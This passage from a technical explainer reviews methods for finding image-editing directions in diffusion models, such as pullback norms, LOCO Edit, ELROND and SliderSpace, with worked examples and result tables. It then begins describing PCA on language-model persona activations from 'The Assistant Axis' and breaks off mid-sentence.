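Haas and colleagues measured how well the projection works by using CLIP to score edited faces against descriptions such as "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". They edited 100 random faces for each attribute and repeated the test ten times. Each cell below gives the average change in a score before and after the projection.

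| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

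Before the projection, only two of the five edits, age and gender, had their largest effect on the intended attribute. The glasses edit, for example, changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by 0.32. After the projection, all five edits affected their intended attribute most. The average unintended change fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while the average intended change fell from 0.48 to 0.41.

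The age edit still changed the glasses score by 0.38, and the glasses edit now changed the hat score by 0.36, up from 0.14 and almost as much as it changed the glasses score. Four of the original edits also changed the gender score by exactly 0.66. This may be the largest change possible, because a stronger effect cannot raise the score once CLIP assigns nearly every edited face to the same gender. CLIP may also have learned some of the same associations as the face model, such as between glasses and age, in which case part of the measured entanglement comes from CLIP.

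Principal components are perpendicular to each other, so projecting one away from another changes nothing. The same is true of singular vectors from a single Jacobian. Removing the change in glasses from a component that changes both age and glasses requires a separate direction for glasses, which here came from labels.

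## Sensitive directions in a diffusion model's noisy image

Haas and colleagues edited a face by shifting the bottleneck activations at every denoising step. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) instead changed the noisy image $x_t$, and did so only once. All the network's information about the picture at step $t$ comes from $x_t$, including what passes through the skip connections, so editing $x_t$ can change the background as well as the face.

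Most directions in $x_t$ are useless, though. When Park and colleagues moved $x_t$ along random directions, the finished pictures were severely distorted. They needed a way to find the few directions that change what the picture shows.

### Measuring a step by its effect on h-space

Two noisy images can differ in every pixel and still lead to nearly the same face, so the distance between their pixels is a poor guide. Park and colleagues measure distance in the h-space instead, because Kwon and colleagues had found it to be locally linear, so that ordinary straight-line distance makes sense there. The first half of the U-Net computes the bottleneck activation $h_t$ from $x_t$. With $J = \partial h_t / \partial x_t$, the *pullback norm* of a small step $v$ is given by

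$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^T J^T J v = \|Jv\|^2 .$$

The squared pullback norm of $v$ is the squared length of the change that $v$ causes in $h_t$. A long step that barely changes $h_t$ therefore has a smaller pullback norm than a short step that changes it a lot. Among steps of ordinary length 1, the first right singular vector $v_1$ changes $h_t$ the most, and its pullback norm is $\sigma_1$.

In a network the size of the Google face model, $x_t$ has 196,608 values and $h_t$ has 32,768. The rank of $J$ is then at most 32,768, so at least 163,840 perpendicular directions in $x_t$ have a pullback norm of zero. Small steps along these directions leave the bottleneck unchanged but may still alter the picture through the skip connections, and the pullback norm does not measure this effect.

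Haas and colleagues measured the effect of changes in $h_t$, whereas Park and colleagues change the input and measure the effect on $h_t$. They use the same subspace iteration to find the singular vectors. Finding fifty vectors took three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three took about ten seconds.

### Five steps to an edit

To edit a photograph, the method goes through five steps:

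1. Run the DDIM process backwards to turn the photograph into starting noise $x_T$.
2. Denoise as usual until step $t$.
3. Compute the leading right singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of $J$ at $x_t$.
4. Move $x_t$ along one of them.
5. Denoise the rest of the way.

Simply adding $\gamma v$ in step 4 sometimes gave noisy pictures. Park and colleagues therefore pass the direction through the network first, a procedure they call *x-space guidance*:

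$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_t(x_t + v) - \epsilon_t(x_t)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the predicted noise caused by the step $v$. Adding this change instead of $v$ gave similar edits with fewer artifacts, especially in Stable Diffusion, though the meaning of a direction could shift slightly.

Park and colleagues say they do not know why this helps. The formula for the predicted clean image $P_t$ makes it, if anything, more puzzling. Rearranging it gives

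$$\epsilon_t(x_t+v) - \epsilon_t(x_t) = \frac{v - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\Delta P_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}},$$

where $\Delta P_t$ is the change in the predicted clean image. The guidance subtracts from $v$ the part that shows up in that image, which is the part one would expect an edit to need.

The edits changed attributes such as age, gender, species and texture, which Park and colleagues named by looking at the results. Edits at the start of generation, $t = T$, changed coarse attributes such as age or species. Edits at $0.6T$ changed details such as the colour of an animal's nose or a facial expression. Some directions were entangled, so adding a beard to a woman also turned her into a man. Park and colleagues attributed this to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data.

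They also projected a random vector onto the space spanned by the leading singular vectors. Moving along the projected vector changed attributes such as the pose without distorting the picture. A random mixture of the $v_i$ can therefore be as usable as a single one, and the test gives no reason to think that the individual $v_i$ are the best directions in that space.

### Carrying a direction to another image

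Suppose a user wants to give the people in ten photographs curly hair. The singular vectors differ from image to image and have no labels, so the user would have to look through a list of edits for each photograph. Park and colleagues want to find the "curly hair" vector for one photograph and transfer it to the other nine.

They make the transfer in h-space. Let $v$ be the direction found at the first image, and $u = Jv/\sigma$ the corresponding change in $h_t$. At the second image, the leading left singular vectors $u'_1, \dots, u'_n$ span the *tangent space*, the changes in $h_t$ that small steps from that image produce most easily. The method projects $u$ onto this space,

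$$u' = \sum_j c_j u'_j, \qquad c_j = u_j'^{\,T} u ,$$

and converts the result back into a step in the second noisy image. Since $J'v'_j = \sigma'_j u'_j$, that step is $\sum_j (c_j/\sigma'_j)\, v'_j$, up to its length.

Geometers call this *parallel transport*. On a curved surface it takes many small moves, with a projection and a rescaling after each, and the result can depend on the route. Park and colleagues do it in one move because they assume that h-space is nearly flat. They base this assumption on the local linearity that Kwon and colleagues observed.

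The method must still compute singular vectors for the second image, but this requires no human input. The transferred edits matched well at $t = T$ but were less satisfactory at $0.6T$, where the method edits fine details. Transferring edits therefore saves the user the most work on coarse attributes.

Earlier that year, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) had built global directions in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*. They compared the leading directions of 100 images at $t = T$ in a pooled version of the h-space, found that directions from different images could be paired with a large overlap, and averaged the closest matches. They cautioned against doing this later in generation, because the few singular values that stand out at $t = T$ become closer to the rest as $t$ falls, leaving many directions of similar importance and no obvious way to pair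 them.

### How the directions change during generation

The second 2023 paper measured how much the tangent spaces differ. For two such spaces, one can find a series of *principal angles* $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, starting with the smallest angle between any vector in the first and any vector in the second. The distance between the spaces is

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \theta_k^2}.$$

It is zero if the spaces coincide. For the 50-dimensional spaces that Park and colleagues used, its maximum is $\sqrt{50} \times \pi/2$, or about 11.1, which occurs when every vector in one space is perpendicular to every vector in the other.

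Among 15 samples, the average distance between pairs was smallest at $t = T$ and grew during generation, which fits the transfer results. Over the same period, the singular vectors in $x_t$, which are the changes the bottleneck is most sensitive to, went from broad smooth patterns to fine ones when viewed as images. Diffusion models likewise settle a picture's layout before its details.

Park and colleagues also compared the tangent spaces at different steps. The spaces stayed similar throughout for models of aligned faces (CelebA-HQ) and of flowers, but became less similar for ImageNet. They conclude that simpler datasets give more consistent directions, though they rely on common opinion about which datasets are simple and do not measure complexity.

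This may be one reason Haas and colleagues could take a vector from one denoising step and add it at every step, but the link is only suggestive because their vectors came from a different Jacobian. They worked with aligned faces, and the same shortcut might fail on ImageNet.

Park and colleagues computed the directions in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using 50 captions from a standard collection. Pairs of captions with higher CLIP similarity had closer tangent spaces, and this relationship was strongest early in generation. Different captions gave very different spaces until about $0.7T$. The distances then shrank, so the text has less influence on the later directions.

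### Directions computed with a prompt

A prompt given to the network alongside $x_t$ changes how $h_t$ depends on $x_t$, so it also changes $J$. Park and colleagues used the prompt only to compute the directions and generated the picture without it. Each of the top three directions computed with the prompt "Lion" made the animal in the photograph more like a lion.

With an empty prompt, the first direction might turn out to be age, pose or anything else, whereas a user who enters "Lion" knows roughly what to expect before seeing any edits. The prompt helps the user interpret the direction because the model learned from captioned images. It also makes the search less open-ended, since a user who has to supply a word will mostly find things they already had in mind.

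How much a prompt narrows the meaning of the directions depends on the word. For "Zebra", the top five directions gave nearly the same result, which shows that perpendicular directions in $x_t$ can have practically the same meaning. For "Chimpanzee", all five results related to chimpanzees but differed, so one would still have to look at them to choose.

Park and colleagues list several failures. Prompts describing a pose or an action sometimes changed who or what was in the picture. Turning a giraffe into a tiger worked badly, probably because the directions come from the current noisy image and cannot change its original shape much. Backgrounds sometimes changed too, and some directions in Stable Diffusion changed the image abruptly. Sweeping changes require editing near $t = T$, but in Stable Diffusion such edits were drastic and unpredictable, except on landscapes.

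### LOCO Edit and the predicted clean image

The h-space exists only in networks with a bottleneck, and users can't mask an image region in it, such as the eyes. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, avoids both problems by measuring how a step in the noisy image $x_t$ changes the predicted clean image $P_t$. Their method, LOCO Edit, uses the Jacobian of this prediction, $J_P = \partial P_t/\partial x_t$. It takes a leading direction for the masked region, subtracts the part that affects the rest of the picture, and adds the result to $x_t$ once.

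The subtraction is practical only if $J_P$ has few important directions. To check this, Chen and colleagues counted how many singular values account for about 98% of the sum of their squares. Between $0.2T$ and $0.7T$, the count was less than a tenth of the number of dimensions in four models, including two built on transformers. Near pure noise and near the clean image, it was close to the number of dimensions. Around $0.7T$, $P_t$ also responded almost linearly to steps of length 40, which helps explain why a single step can make a visible edit.

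Their theoretical argument assumes that images lie on a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other. If the columns of $M_k$ are a basis of the $k$-th subspace, the best estimate of the clean image is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\sum_k w_k\, M_k M_k^T x_t ,$$

where the weights $w_k$ depend on $x_t$ and add up to 1. Each term projects the noisy image onto one subspace. However $x_t$ changes, the estimate stays within the combined subspaces, so the rank of its Jacobian cannot exceed their total dimension.

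This explains why the top directions keep a picture realistic, but not why a single direction should move only the lips. With one subspace, the Jacobian is $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,MM^T$ and all its non-zero singular values are equal, so any perpendicular set of directions within the subspace is an equally valid set of singular vectors. The values are equal because of the assumption that variance is the same in all directions within a subspace, which is unlikely to hold for real photographs.

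Another formula says more about the individual directions. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, use a known expression for the covariance of the clean images that could have led to a given $x_t$. Combining it with the derivative of the best estimate gives, for an ideal denoiser,

$$J_P = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,\text{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t).$$

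The leading singular vectors of this Jacobian are therefore principal components, computed over all the clean images compatible with one noisy image. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so its left and right singular vectors are the same, and adding one of them to $x_t$ adds the same pattern, rescaled, to the predicted image. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that their directions for eyes, lips and noses look like those features.

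In a comparison of LOCO Edit with other methods on faces, people judged a local edit successful if it changed only one major feature, such as the eyes or the hair. They judged a transfer successful if the same feature changed in another photograph.

| Method | Local edits | Transfers | Images needed | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1 | 8 s |
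| Jacobian of the predicted noise | 0.37 | 0.24 | 1 | 44 s |
| Kwon and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.58 | 100 | 475 s |
| LOCO Edit | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1 | 79 s |

Two other methods did no better than 0.55 on local edits and 0.66 on transfers. However, there were only 15 directions per method, and the local test favours LOCO Edit, which had a mask to work with. The local test also counts a good change of age as a failure, because it alters the skin and hair together. The results therefore can't settle whether the predicted clean image is better than the h-space for measuring the effect of a step. The transfer result is more impressive, since LOCO Edit adds the same vector to the new image without any projection. The transferred edit still worked despite moderate differences in position, and had almost no effect on images that lacked the feature.

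Chen and colleagues also tried the Jacobian from $h_t$ to the predicted noise, which Haas and colleagues had used, and saw hardly any change. In a small model, they found that changing $h_t$ while holding $x_t$ fixed barely affected the prediction. Haas and colleagues got clear edits, probably because they added their vector at every denoising step and the small effects built up.

Some attributes were hard to find without text. In text-to-image models, Chen and colleagues needed a prompt to add glasses or to change curly hair, which was the example Park and colleagues had used to motivate their transfer method. Li and colleagues, who use a similar method, report that they did better than supervised methods on some facial attributes.

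### Other ways to measure distance

Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, treat the uneven sensitivity of $h_t$ as a defect. They found that in an ordinary diffusion model, a smooth path between the starting noise for two images of men could pass through noise that produces an image of a woman. They added a training penalty that pushes the map from $x_t$ to $h_t$ to preserve angles and relative distances. If the penalty worked perfectly, all steps of the same length would change $h_t$ equally, and the pullback norm could no longer rank directions. This is impossible when $h_t$ has fewer dimensions than $x_t$, but the ranking becomes less informative as training gets closer to it.

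Karczewski and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which concerns long paths. Suppose we measure a path in the starting noise $x_T$ by the length, in pixel space, of the path it traces among the finished images. The shortest path between two images is then a straight line in pixel space, which is a cross-fade, so the image halfway between two faces is a double exposure. The deterministic sampling process pairs every possible array of pixels with some starting noise, so some path in $x_T$ always produces this cross-fade. A GAN's latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than its images, so it may contain no codes for the double exposures, and the shortest path then has to go through images the GAN can make.

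The proof does not apply directly to the method of Park and colleagues, which measures small steps at one noise level by their effect in the smaller h-space. It also doesn't establish whether a particular singular vector makes a good edit. Over long paths, their metric doesn't determine a unique shortest path, because a path can move in directions of zero pullback norm without getting longer.

Karczewski and colleagues instead use the *Fisher–Rao metric*, which measures how much a step changes the whole probability distribution of clean images that could have led to $x_t$. It is almost zero at $x_T$, since pure noise could have come from almost any image, so they treat the noise level as an extra coordinate. The shortest path between two photographs then adds noise until enough of the first is gone, and removes noise to reveal the second. The length of this path had almost no correlation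 (about −7%) with a standard estimate of how different two images look to people.

At a fixed noise level, their metric is a multiple of $J_P$, so its leading directions are the same as those of the unmasked Jacobian in LOCO Edit, in the same order. The two differ in the length they assign to each step and in whether they allow comparison between noise levels.

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, object to the h-space because information can bypass it through the skip connections. They measure a step by how much it changes the *score*, which is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative constant, and they look for the smallest changes instead of the largest. The two approaches can still favour the same directions, as the equation for x-space guidance shows. If a step of length 1 changes $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,P_t$ by 0.9 in the same direction, it changes $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$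 by only 0.1. A step that mostly changes the predicted image therefore has little effect on the predicted noise, while a step that the network treats as added noise has a large effect.

Saito and Matsubara used this to find paths along which the picture stays realistic. They took three consecutive frames from each of 26 videos of buildings and reconstructed the middle frame from the other two. The mean squared error was 0.0028, compared with 0.0059 for the next best method. They left testing edits along individual directions for future work.

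## ELROND: principal components of gradients in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can turn one prompt into very different pictures. "An image of an elf" may produce a Christmas helper or an armoured warrior, depending only on the random noise. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) look for directions that let a user explore these variations. They compute thousands of gradients, each of which depends on a Jacobian, and run PCA on them.

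An ELROND edit changes the *embedding* of one word, the vector that represents the word inside the model. If $e$ is the embedding of "elf", the edit replaces it with $e + \lambda d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In SDXL, the diffusion model used in most of the paper's tests, $e$ has 2,048 coordinates.

### From two images to a gradient

To get one gradient for the word "cat", the method goes through these steps:

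1. Generate 10,000 images from the prompt "A picture of a cat" and pick two of them.
2. Add noise to the first image.
3. Have the network predict a clean image $P$ from the noisy one.
4. Compute the squared error between $P$ and the second image, $x$.
5. Backpropagate this error to the embedding of "cat".

With $J = \partial P/\partial e$ and $r = P - x$, the chain rule gives

$$g = \nabla_e \|P - x\|^2 = 2J^T r .$$

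(SDXL denoises compressed images, so $P$ and $x$ are compressed too.) A small step along $-g$ moves the prediction towards the second image. If the two cats differ in some way that no small change to the embedding can produce, $J^T$ maps that part of the difference to zero. The gradient is still a mixture of everything the word can influence, so Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 gradients and decompose them. Each gradient takes one run of reverse-mode differentiation, and the method doesn't need the products with $J$ that power iteration uses.

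ELROND adds noise only at the highest level, because the embedding has the most influence there. Almost nothing of the first image survives at that level, so the prediction is close to the average of all the pictures that the prompt can produce. This makes $r$ roughly that average minus the second image, and it hardly depends on the first.

### What PCA on the gradients measures

Suppose that $J$ is the same for every pair. Then the covariance of the gradients is

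$$\text{Cov}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,2J^T(r-\bar r)\,(r-\bar r)^T J\, 2\,\big] = 4\,J^T\,\text{Cov}(r)\,J ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r$. This is the pullback metric $J^TJ$, weighted by the variation among the model's own images. The variance of the gradients along a unit step $v$ is $4\,(Jv)^T\,\text{Cov}(r)\,(Jv)$, so $v$ ranks highly if it changes the prediction a lot and if the change resembles the ways in which pictures from this prompt already differ. If $\text{Cov}(r) = s^2 I$, the covariance becomes $4s^2J^TJ$, and the principal components are simply the right singular vectors of $J$.

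Real images are far from that special case, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. In the age-and-glasses example, let $J$ be the matrix $A$ and suppose that the prompt's images vary a lot in age (variance 9) and little in glasses (variance 1), independently. Then

$$J^T\,\text{Cov}(r)\,J = \begin{pmatrix} 37 & 20 \\ 20 & 13 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector is about $(0.87, 0.49)$. A unit step along it raises age by 2.23 and glasses by 1.86, while the top direction of the Jacobian alone raises both by 2.12. The weighting favours age, but the direction is still entangled.

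$J$ changes with the noise, which differs from pair to pair. If $r$ averages zero for every $J$, as it roughly should at the highest noise level, the covariance is the average of $4J^T\text{Cov}(r)J$ over all values of $J$. ELROND therefore returns the same list of directions for a word in every image. A direction that matters only for some noise patterns will rank lower than it would in a Jacobian computed for one of those patterns.

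Engineers use a similar average to simplify simulations with many inputs. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) averages $\nabla f\,\nabla f^T$ over random inputs to a function $f$. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the directions along which $f$ changes most on average, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared rate of change along its eigenvector. This method varies the function's inputs, while ELROND keeps the embedding fixed and varies the noise and the target image. In the paper's bound, the number of gradients needed to estimate the $k$-th eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but with the square of $\lambda_1/\lambda_k$, so weak components can need many more gradients than strong ones.

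Skierś and colleagues similarly found that a small set of gradients was enough to find the main directions, but that removing most of the spurious directions took about 30,000 gradients. They recommend that number in an appendix, although their main experiments used 10,000.

### A test with known attributes

Nobody knows exactly which directions ELROND should find for a word like "cat", so Skierś and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model on pictures of single shapes. The squares varied only in colour, which takes three numbers (red, green and blue). The triangles also varied in size, and the circles in size and position. A fixed linear map turned these attributes into a 64-dimensional embedding, so the researchers knew exactly which directions should matter.

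For each shape, ELROND collected gradients at 20 noise levels, estimated how many dimensions the gradients filled, and kept that many principal components. *Recall* is the share of the true subspace that lies within the recovered one, and *precision* is the share of the recovered subspace that lies within the true one.

| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
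| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

These are good results, since a random four-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space would have an average recall of only 0.06. The circle's lower precision comes entirely from the two extra dimensions, since $0.968 \times 6/8 = 0.726$. When Skierś and colleagues moved the embedding along those two dimensions, the image changed six to nine times as much as along random directions outside the recovered subspace. This is probably because the model's training covered only a few of the 64 dimensions and left its response to the others unconstrained.

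The test checks the subspace as a whole, though, not the individual components. Rotating the components within the subspace could make each one mix colour, size and position without changing either score. A second check, on single gradients, used 100 pairs of circles. The gradient's alignment with each true attribute direction correlated with the actual difference in that attribute, from 0.37 for green to 0.74 for horizontal position. This shows that the gradients contain the right information, but not that PCA separates it into one attribute per component.

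For SDXL there is no true subspace to compare with, so Skierś and colleagues moved the embedding the same distance along discovered and random directions and used DreamSim, a measure of perceptual distance, to measure the change in the image. For "cat", the average change was 0.230 for discovered directions and 0.068 for random ones, and the ratio was also close to three for the other four concepts. The model is clearly more sensitive to the discovered directions. However, random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat, and the test does not show whether the components do better than the plain singular vectors of $J$.

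### SliderSpace and the choice of an outside model

An older method lets a separate network decide how images differ. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, generate about 5,000 images from a prompt, compute their CLIP embeddings and run PCA on those. A component $v_i$ is not yet an edit, because CLIP cannot generate anything. For each component they therefore train a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights for the generator, to minimise

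$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i,\, v_i),$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in the image's CLIP embedding when the adapter is on. The strength of the adapter then works as a slider. Training 64 sliders took just under two hours on one A100 graphics processor, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled sliders from pairs of images showing their effects.

Gandikota and colleagues mostly used SDXL-DMD, a faster version of SDXL that needs only four denoising steps but produces less varied images. In side-by-side comparisons, people found grids of images made with random sliders more diverse than the ordinary output 72.4% of the time and more useful 66.0% of the time. They preferred a set of 64 sliders for artistic styles even to prompts with the names of real artists, in 54% of comparisons for diversity and 63% for usefulness.

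Skierś and colleagues object to relying on CLIP because it may overlook variations that it represents poorly, or pick out ones that the generator cannot produce. To show that CLIP and SDXL organise images differently, they moved SDXL's text embedding in a straight line from one concept to another, for example from "person" to "old person", and tracked the CLIP embeddings of the resulting images. Across 700 such paths, the straight-line distance between the endpoints in CLIP's embedding space was only 17% of the path's length, which they take as evidence of strong curvature.

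The average cosine between consecutive steps was −0.47. If the CLIP embeddings jittered independently around a fixed point, each step would tend to undo the last, and the cosine would be −0.5. Much of the "curvature" may therefore be jitter between neighbouring images, in which case the 17% would depend on the number of steps.

The general worry is still reasonable, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's biases may hide culturally specific or subtle artistic variations. They got similar overall results with another encoder, DINO-v2, and used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to find finer controls for people. But an outside encoder can also help. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so a large variation in its embeddings is more likely to be something people can describe. ELROND instead uses squared error, which can be large for two pictures of the same cat in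 different parts of the frame. Skierś and colleagues tried aligning the objects before computing the error, but the resulting edits came no closer to the target images.

The ELROND paper compared the methods by applying random mixtures of three directions to SDXL-DMD. ELROND's images were more diverse than SliderSpace's, as measured by DreamSim. Some of that diversity could have come from changing backgrounds, so Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, rated how much the concept and the background changed in 300 pairs of images per method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Changes to the concept scored 4.76 for ELROND with PCA, 4.79 for ELROND with a sparse autoencoder and 4.67 for SliderSpace. Changes to the background scored 1.87, 1.61 and 1.65. Most of the variation was in the concept for all three, though the PCA version changed the background a little more than SliderSpace did.

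Forty people then made 764 comparisons between collages from the PCA version and collages from SliderSpace, SDXL or SDXL-DMD. They preferred ELROND for diversity and creativity, and its quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unedited model. Like the ratings, these comparisons tested variety and did not require anyone to say what a single direction did.

ELROND's advantage also depends partly on computation. When ELROND and SliderSpace were both limited to about 75 minutes on four graphics cards, ELROND had only around 2,500 gradients. Its images were still more diverse on four of the five concepts, though only barely for "dog" (0.515 against 0.512), while SliderSpace's were more diverse for "car". SliderSpace's images also matched the prompt slightly better on four of the five concepts.

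SliderSpace did less well in *RankT2I*, where Allada and Yanardag (2026) compared it with their own method. On FLUX, its directions for cityscapes and ancient ruins mainly changed the colour tone. On a diffusion model, its third and fourth directions for landscapes both appeared to add rows to a field of grass, although the underlying CLIP components are perpendicular. Allada and Yanardag's method avoids unnamed directions by starting with words. A vision-language model lists possible edits, an editing model tries them, and an algorithm keeps a varied set of those that work. Finding 100 edits with the diffusion model took 43 minutes, compared with 392 for SliderSpace.

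### PCA or a sparse autoencoder

ELROND can decompose its gradients with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead of PCA. This is a network trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary. An encoder gives every entry a score and sets all but the $k$ highest to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining entries, weighted by their scores:

$$h = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(g-b)\big), \qquad \hat g = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b .$$

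Training minimises $\|g - \hat g\|^2$, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ become the editing directions. Skierś and colleagues used a dictionary of 2,048 entries with $k = 32$. The entries need not be perpendicular, and different gradients can use different entries.

To compare the two versions, ELROND measures how closely SDXL-DMD's edited images match those of the original SDXL. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for random mixtures of three directions. In the last column, the directions come from SDXL instead of SDXL-DMD.

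| Concept | No edit | SliderSpace | PCA | SAE | SAE, from SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.6 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Cat | 38.8 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Dog | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.0 | 25.1 | 24.1 |
| Monster | 104.0 | 136.9 | 107.5 | 99.6 | 95.1 |
| Person | 86.9 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 38.9 | 33.6 |

The SAE did better than PCA on every concept, though only slightly on "car". PCA also did worse than SliderSpace on "cat" and "person", and worse than the unedited model on "monster". Yet PCA covered more of SDXL's range than the SAE did on every concept except "person". On "monster", the share of SDXL's images that the model covered rose from 0.11 to 0.54 with PCA and to 0.48 with the SAE. But PCA also produced more images unlike anything from SDXL.

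Skierś and colleagues explain that an SAE places more dictionary entries where gradients are common, so choosing entries at random roughly approximates the model's own distribution, while PCA gives only the span of the gradients. Their sampling may exaggerate this difference because they draw principal components at random and apply the same overall strength, so a component with a tiny share of the variance can be applied as strongly as the first. GANSpace measures its sliders in standard deviations, and a similar scaling here might have improved PCA's score.

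The FID also doesn't measure how easy the directions are to understand, and the study with 40 people included only the PCA version. To inspect everything, a user would have to look at 65 to 95 principal components per concept, compared with 1,425 to 1,880 active SAE entries.

Allowing directions that aren't perpendicular doesn't guarantee separate attributes either. Suppose, in the age-and-glasses example, that each pair of images differed only in age or only in glasses. The gradients would lie along $A^T(1,0) = (2,1)$ and $A^T(0,1) = (1,2)$, and an SAE could recover these two directions. But a step along $(2,1)$ would still add glasses as well as age. Changing age alone requires a step along $(2,-1)$, which comes from inverting $A$, whereas backpropagation multiplies by $A^T$.

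Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that SAEs can also be unstable, learning substantially different dictionaries from the same data when the random seed changes. In their tests on artificial data, a common type of SAE recovered a known dictionary of about 3,000 entries almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98) but mostly failed with 12,000 (0.18). They improved consistency by optimising the scores separately for each input, without an encoder. PCA has no random seed, and Skierś and colleagues found that PCA subspaces from two independent sets of 25,000 gradients overlapped by 93%. They did not report the same test for their SAE.

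Most work on SAEs in image models uses activations instead of gradients and doesn't compare the results with PCA. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) found SAE features in SDXL Turbo that a user can paint onto part of an image, but compared them with single neurons and whole activations rather than with PCA. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested PCA directly in Stable Diffusion and reports that removing any of the top five principal components for each of four concepts mostly gave no coherent change.

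High-variance directions can cause problems for SAEs too. In FLUX.1, a few dozen principal components contain most of the variance of the activations. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the raw activations, and more than 99% of the dictionary entries went unused. An SAE minimises squared error, so it too reduces its error most by reconstructing the directions of greatest variance. They reduced the unused share to below 30% by using PCA to give every direction equal variance before training.

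### Directions without a clear meaning

Both versions of ELROND return some directions that people cannot interpret. Skierś and colleagues show some that barely change the picture and others that fill it with strange textures or chaotic pixels. They do not say how common either kind of failure is.

Although the method looks for sensitive directions, some edits have no visible effect, possibly because the gradients measure changes in the predicted image at the noisiest step, and later steps can undo these changes. The PCA version also keeps any component with more than about 0.12% of the variance, which includes some weak ones. The chaotic edits may come from moving too far along a direction, since a gradient describes small steps and the main experiments used a strength of 40, or 60 for "person". When Skierś and colleagues varied the strength from 1 to 100 on "monster", diversity rose and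 the match with the prompt fell smoothly, so there was no obvious point at which to stop.

ELROND changes a single word, so in a picture of a monster and a car, a user can edit each one separately. At high strengths, though, changing one word sometimes altered the other subject too, because each word's embedding also depends on the words around it.

A direction with a clear meaning may still be a poor way to control the image. Shabalin and colleagues found an "anime style" feature that worked on the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two image generators. In one example, doubling the strength of a feature for "red dress" made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

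## Principal components of a language model's personas

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers produces an activation for every token. PCA works on these activations as it does on a GAN's, but researchers first have to collect activations that differ in an interesting way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* by having models play hundreds of characters.

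They wanted to locate the Assistant, the helpful character that chatbots play by default. A *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, can write as almost any character. Further training, called *post-training*, teaches it to answer as the Assistant.

### One vector per role

Lu and colleagues used three openly available chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). With help from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "hive". The procedure then goes as follows:

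1. Write five system prompts for each role, which are standing instructions that tell the model to play it.
2. Ask the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Have a language model judge whether each answer plays the role fully, plays it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or does not play it.
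4. Average the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the "fully" answers to get one vector for the role, and do the same separately for the "somewhat" answers.
5. Subtract the mean of all these vectors and run PCA on them.

A role got a vector for each category in which it had at least ten answers, and many roles got two vectors. PCA therefore ran on 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

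The averaging in step 4 determines what PCA can find. If $h$ is the activation for one answer, its covariance splits into two parts:

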